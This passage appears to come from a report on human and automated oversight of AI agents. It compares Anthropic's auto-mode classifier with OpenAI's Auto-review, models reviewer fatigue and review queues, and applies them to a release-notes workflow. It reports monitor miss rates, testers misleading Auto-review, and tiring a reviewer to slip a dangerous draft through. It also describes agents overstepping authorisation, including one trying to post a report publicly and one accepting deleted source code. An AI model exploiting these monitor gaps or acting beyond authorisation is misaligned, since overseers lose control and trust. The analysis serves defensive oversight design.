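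On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an answer from the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. The researchers also set 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage. The agent undid the damage in eight of them after seeing what had changed. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, and the changes stayed in staging, where the user could reject them. In one of these, a deployment script had deleted the source code.

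The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the missing source code. YoloFS covers only files, so a company would still need a separate staging channel for web posts. But its results support the plan for the release notes, in which the agent drafts freely and a person decides once, before anything becomes permanent.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic addresses unread prompts with auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode by 12 November 2026. Unattended runs still started in manual mode, so a scheduled release-notes job would use auto mode only if the company selected it.

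Anthropic describes the order of decisions:

1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or company has written, but sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for every Python script.
2. It allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder.
3. A classifier, which is a second model, judges everything else, including most shell commands and calls to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.
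5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The last step needs a user. In Anthropic's original description, an unattended run stopped when it reached either limit, but in the later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. A company that expects repeated blocks to stop an overnight job should therefore test whether they do.

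#### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file searches. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool results, which could expose it directly to planted text. A separate program scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

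Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of input. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. With only the tool calls, it let the fewest bad actions through but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

This design has a drawback when the agent publishes something. The classifier can read the hospital's name in the agent's draft post, but not the line in the ticket saying that the hospital reported the crash in confidence. GitHub's threat-detection job can't read the ticket either. Anthropic offers a partial remedy by letting a small program attach a note for the classifier to a tool's result. The company could use these notes to label restricted tickets as confidential. The program should take the label from a field that only staff can edit, because a stranger may have written part of the ticket.

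Under newer default rules, the classifier is also supposed to block internal file paths, code names, account identifiers and similar details in a public comment or pull request unless the user authorised them for that audience. The listed examples don't include customers' names, so the company should add its own rule for them.

Anthropic describes one case from its own offices that resembles PixelLeak. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

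#### Two stages and their errors

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it says block, it then looks at the same material again and reasons through the decision. Anthropic measured the errors at each stage:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
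| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 6.6% | 17% |
| Leaks missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. That trade-off suits a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls a day. A company that publishes once a week could use the first stage alone. If its 8.5% false-alarm rate held for release notes, it would raise about four false alarms a year, and a person will read each draft anyway.

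The 17% represents roughly nine actions, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic measured these rates with an older classifier model and has since added rules, so current rates may differ.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier could make the same error if it treated an instruction to publish the release notes as permission for every detail in them. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for people who do read every approval prompt.

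The classifier also applies limits that a user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". But it reads them from the transcript each time, and Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A company that wants a person to approve every post should use a permission rule instead. In an interactive session, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt even in auto mode.

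### OpenAI's version

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can edit files and run commands but has no network access by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that turning on the automated reviewer doesn't change those limits, only who answers when the agent asks to go beyond them. The reviewer has nothing to review if the user has turned approvals off.

In the OpenAI snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer refused seven of the other 720. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

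Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases. It missed 9.7% of the overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's auto mode, but the two companies used different cases, and Anthropic's came from real sessions. When OpenAI added injection cases involving deleted or altered data, the catch rate for injections fell to 90.2%. OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

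The Trajectory Labs evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, offers a more direct comparison. The attacks all failed against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time with neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves account for more of the resistance than the classifier does.

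Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox. The release-notes company would need to keep its publishing tool outside the sandbox, because otherwise the agent could post the hospital's name without review.

### Do people get more done?

Anthropic says that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Those users had chosen auto mode, which was not yet the default. People who switch on a feature for long unattended runs may already have been the most productive, or may have had work that suited it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after they switched, or adjusted for how much they already used Claude Code, so existing differences between users could explain the entire 25%.

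The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the pull requests, and someone still has to review each one. Anthropic could settle the question by giving auto mode to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their finished work with that of the other teams.

In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This follows fairly directly from removing the approval prompts and doesn't mean that Claude finishes nine times as much work.

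Vorwerck's customer interviews are more useful for deciding where to require human approval. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding. When the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he turns auto mode off and checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical. But both kept human approval for messages the agent sends to other people, and release notes reach far more people than a Slack message does.

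### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

The vendors compare automated reviewers with how people respond to approval prompts, which is a low standard. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. If the safety systems flag harmless near misses more often in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

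Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people stop reading prompts, but they blame the way companies build and deploy agents. They argue that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the attention, judgment and practical skill it requires. They trace the problem to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

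Auto mode seems open to this criticism. After hours without an interruption, the classifier can block three actions in a row and leave the decision to a user who has lost track of the work. Restoring all the prompts wouldn't help much, since people's attention also fades when they answer prompts all day. Mitchell and colleagues instead want people to review batches of related work, programs to check whatever needs no judgment, and agents to have fixed limits on what they may do alone. A vendor of automated reviewers could accept most of these proposals.

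Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write smooth summaries that nobody questions. If the approval rate were the measure of success, the rise from 93% to 97% would count as progress whether the agent had improved or its users had stopped checking its work. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

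Their evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is also incomplete. Some of it is developers' own accounts, and the cited brain-activity study involved people writing essays with a language model. The paper reports no experiment that tracked reviewers of agents' work over several months. To the objection that users will adapt, as they did with search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions already under way. That explains why reviewing an agent's actions is harder, but not whether people get better or worse at it with practice.

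Several of their remedies are cheap enough for the release-notes company to try without waiting for better evidence:

- The reviewer can look through the tickets and list what must stay private before she sees the draft, so that the agent's wording doesn't shape her judgment.
- She can write the notes herself from time to time, so that she still knows the tickets and the customers.
- The company can give the job to someone who isn't under pressure to get the release out.

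Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust to whatever the company measures. A reviewer who knows her employer times her could leave the draft open while she does something else.

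## Models of review capacity: how many gates a workflow can bear

Every approval request uses some of the reviewer's attention, so unnecessary gates can make review at the necessary ones less reliable. How much depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which nobody appears to have measured for people checking agents' drafts. We can still use simple models to find which facts matter most. One estimates how reviewers' reliability falls as work piles up, and another estimates how long drafts wait.

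### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard that gives each of an agent's proposed actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The model sets her reliability on her l-th review at

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. Until then, she catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

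Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases, and varied the share that went to the reviewer:

| Capacity C | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, even a tired reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions she sees, while an action that runs automatically gets no human check. An extra review can therefore do harm only by tiring her before a later one. The order of the work matters a great deal. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, about 52% of them would get through under the formula, with C = 25 and every action reviewed. Turan's figure is 57%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late.

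Turan acknowledges that the advice to review less follows from the assumed fatigue. The study had no human subjects. When Turan left fatigue out and weighed only missed dangers against false alarms, the best policy was to send almost all of the same 125 actions to the reviewer. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous and classed two-thirds of them that way, a far higher share than in a normal day's work. Three reviewers simulated by a language model agreed only moderately about the risks.

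Other assumptions about fatigue are just as plausible. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models people as improving while they warm up, then declining slowly at first and faster later. Its reviewers are also simulated, and they start each session fresh.

Field evidence from medicine fits neither curve well. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts' cancer detection did not decline over as many as 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, and they raised fewer false alarms as they went on. Under Turan's formula with C = 25, their reliability would have fallen to 20% by the 65th case. However, they were specialists doing one familiar task, and they chose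 their own pace and breaks. Anthropic's paid testers, who approved commands in a coding study, did worse late in their sessions. A company can't take its value of C from either group, so it has to test its own reviewers at different points in the day.

### Sixty drafts a day

Suppose the release-notes company extends its workflow to all its products and to replies on its public issue page. It now produces 60 drafts a day, of which 20 draw on private tickets. The other 40 come from sessions that can read only public material, so they can't leak a ticket. One person reviews the drafts, with C = 25.

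If she reviews all 60 drafts, her reliability is 100% for the first 25, then falls from 98% on the 26th to 30% on the last, for an average of 79% over the day. If she reviews only the 20 private drafts, she never reaches her capacity, and her reliability in the model stays at 100%.

That 100% assumes a perfect fresh reviewer and a perfect rule for choosing the 20. The table relaxes both assumptions. It assumes that private drafts arrive evenly through the day and are all equally likely to contain a leak. In the last column, a fresh reviewer catches half of the leaks she sees, and fatigue reduces that rate in the same proportion as before.

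| What she reviews | Leaks caught, perfect when fresh | Leaks caught, 50% when fresh |
|---|---|---|
| All 60, in order of arrival | 79% | 40% |
| The 20 private drafts | 100% | 50% |
| 16 of the private drafts, because the rule misses 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 12 of the private drafts, because the rule misses 8 | 60% | 30% |
| All 60, starting with the 16 that the rule finds | 94% | 47% |

Choosing which drafts to review beats reviewing them all only if the rule finds at least 16 of the 20, however good the fresh reviewer is. But if she catches only half the leaks, the other half will get through even with the best choice of drafts, so the company would gain more by improving her screen or removing names before the agent reads the tickets. Measured catch rates for people reviewing agents' work make 50% a more realistic starting point than 100%.

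When the rule for identifying risky drafts is unreliable, reviewing the riskiest drafts first works better than reviewing only those, because the reviewer still sees the ones the rule missed. It also takes her longer. At five minutes each, reviewing all 60 drafts takes five hours, while reviewing only 20 takes an hour and 40 minutes. The company also has to collect the drafts before she starts, because a risky draft that arrives at four o'clock can't be reviewed first.

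The rule should depend on what the drafting session could read. A program can check whether a session had access to the tracker, but using a model to look for private details in the finished text involves guesswork. Turan's guard relied on guesswork about the action itself, and could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer too. The company's problem is easier, as long as private text can't enter a supposedly public session through a saved file.

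Some experimental evidence supports having people review only selected cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a test by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in the test were misbehaving covertly, so the size of the gain may not carry over to publishing.

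#### Several gates for each draft

Extra gates on the same draft also use up the reviewer's capacity. Suppose she handles only the 20 private drafts but approves a plan for each one before she sees the text. She then makes 40 decisions a day, and her average reliability on the finished texts falls from 100% to 94%. If she also approves eight ticket searches per draft, she makes 200 decisions a day, and that reliability falls to 36%.

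This calculation assumes that a quick click to approve a search is as tiring as reading a full draft, so it probably exaggerates the loss. But approving searches would have to catch a lot of leaks to make up for even part of that loss. A program that limits the session to selected tickets controls the searches without using the reviewer's attention.

### How long a draft waits

If a reviewer can clear m drafts an hour and a drafts arrive each hour, the simplest queue model gives the average time from a draft's arrival to her decision as

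T = 1/(m − a)

A reviewer who spends an average of five minutes on a draft clears 12 an hour:

| Drafts arriving per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time per draft, including review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |

Going from 10 arrivals to 11 doubles the delay. At 12 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

The formula assumes that a single reviewer takes drafts in order of arrival and does nothing else. It also assumes that drafts arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate lower than the rate at which she can review them. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with most reviews short and a few long. The result is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to a busy release morning. If 20 drafts arrive together, she finishes the last one about 100 minutes later, even if nothing else arrives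 all day.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for other patterns of review time:

wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average review time, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. With 10 arrivals an hour, the total time is 30 minutes in the exponential case (c = 1), 17.5 minutes if every review takes exactly five minutes (c = 0), and 67.5 minutes if c = 2. A few very complicated drafts can therefore delay all the others, even if the average review time stays the same.

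Bartolucci and Vivo use this to explain how AI can save time on the average task and still slow down the whole workflow. When errors get past review, the same people have to spend a long time repairing them. After a leak, for example, the company's reviewer might have to take down the page, find out who saw it and write to the hospital.

Delay is a minor problem for the 60 daily drafts. Spread over eight hours, they take an average of 13 minutes each, including the wait, compared with 6 minutes if only the 20 private drafts go to review. Few readers would notice a release note arriving seven minutes later. More importantly, the shorter queue leaves more time for careful checking. If opening the tickets behind each draft doubles the review time to ten minutes, 60 drafts need ten hours and no longer fit in the day. The 20 private drafts still fit, at an average of 17 minutes each.

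The longer a draft waits, the more important it is to recheck the tickets before posting. *ZeroGate* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, repeats its safety check after any wait.

### What one company did when the queue grew

The simple queue model assumes that a reviewer takes the same care however many drafts are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo expect her to take less care when more are waiting, because each minute she spends on one draft delays all the others. In their model, a reviewer trying to keep total delay down lets more drafts through unchecked when the queue is long.

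In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests made at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI. By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

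Review became thinner as the load grew:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read the code in those and found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had examined the extra pull requests as closely as before, the number of reviews with comments would probably have risen too.

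In 2025, the time from first commit to completion rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of pull requests. This overall figure fell in 2026, but pull requests that received written human comments remained slower than before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review, since its reviewers had not become faster.

Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and follow-up fixes did not clearly increase. That is encouraging for code, although both measures can miss defects and security incidents. It is much less reassuring for publishing, where staff can't reverse a leak. The study covers only one company, and its developers chose when to start using AI, so other changes at the company may explain some of the shift in review.

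### Keeping the load below capacity

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states the basic limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is now the total reviewer time available. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the available time delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the limit an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it mainly to institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. The release-notes company decides how many drafts its own agents produce, so it can set a maximum.

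*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting such a limit for each reviewer and, when the workload exceeds it, slowing down the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. In Turan's model, two people who each review 30 of the 60 drafts average 99%, compared with 79% for one person who reviews them all.

The company also needs to limit how much work outsiders can create for the reviewer. If every comment on the public issue page produces a draft reply for review, a stranger can tire the reviewer with harmless comments before a dangerous draft arrives. In Turan's simulation of a similar attack, a reviewer who saw 88% of routine actions let the dangerous one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A reviewer who saw 26% caught it every time after 50 and began to miss it only after about 100. Replies that need no private data should therefore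 stay out of the reviewer's queue, and the company should cap how many drafts any one outsider can trigger.

### Ways to save attention

Many methods that work for reversible tasks fail for publishing, because they let some text out before anyone has checked it.

| Method | What it saves | Does it protect a secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Batching: the reviewer reads several drafts in one sitting | Interruptions and repeated reading of the same tickets | Yes, if nothing goes out before she has decided on each draft |
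| Sampling: she reads some drafts and the rest go out | Most of the reading | No, except in the drafts she reads |
| Fixed templates: a program publishes sentences that staff wrote in advance | Nearly all daily review | Yes, if staff have approved every possible output and there is no free text |
| Delayed release: a draft goes out after an hour unless someone objects | Nearly all daily review | Only if someone reads it and objects in time |
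| Recall window: the text goes out at once, and staff can withdraw it | All review before publication | No |

Batching is the safest of these for free text. It lets the reviewer put private drafts first and notice when two drafts reveal more together than either does alone. It doesn't reduce the number of drafts she has to judge, so a batch should be small enough to finish before she tires. The screen should also require a separate decision on each draft, because a single button for the whole batch makes it easy to approve drafts she hasn't read.

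If the reviewer read only one private draft in ten, she would miss about nine leaks in ten. Sampling is still useful for testing the rule that selects drafts for review, and Jarmak recommends checking some unflagged cases to do this. Suppose the rule finds 16 of the 20 private drafts, which leaves the reviewer nine of her 25 daily reviews. If she uses them on a random selection of the other 44 drafts, she has a 61% chance each day of seeing at least one of the four that the rule missed. Over five days the chance is about 99%. Once she recognises one, the company can correct the rule.

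A long run of clean samples is not a good reason to stop reviewing private drafts. Jarmak argues that some irreversible actions should always need human approval, however good the system's record. Leaks may be so rare that a year without one proves little, and a single leak could do serious harm.

Templates, such as the prewritten bug descriptions, save the reviewer more attention than any other method that also keeps secrets safe. If 8 of the 20 private drafts only need to announce a fix in a standard category, she has 12 left to review. Readers learn less from a standard sentence, so the company would still write full descriptions of important fixes and send those to her.

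Delayed release treats silence as approval, so it is most likely to fail when the reviewer has too much to read, which is also when a company is most tempted to use it. A recall window is worse, because the text is already public when the window opens. Jarmak notes that a checkpoint after an irreversible step can only record what happened. Staff can correct a wrong version number, and replace a leaked password if they notice in time, but they can't take back the hospital's name, which subscribers may already have received by email.
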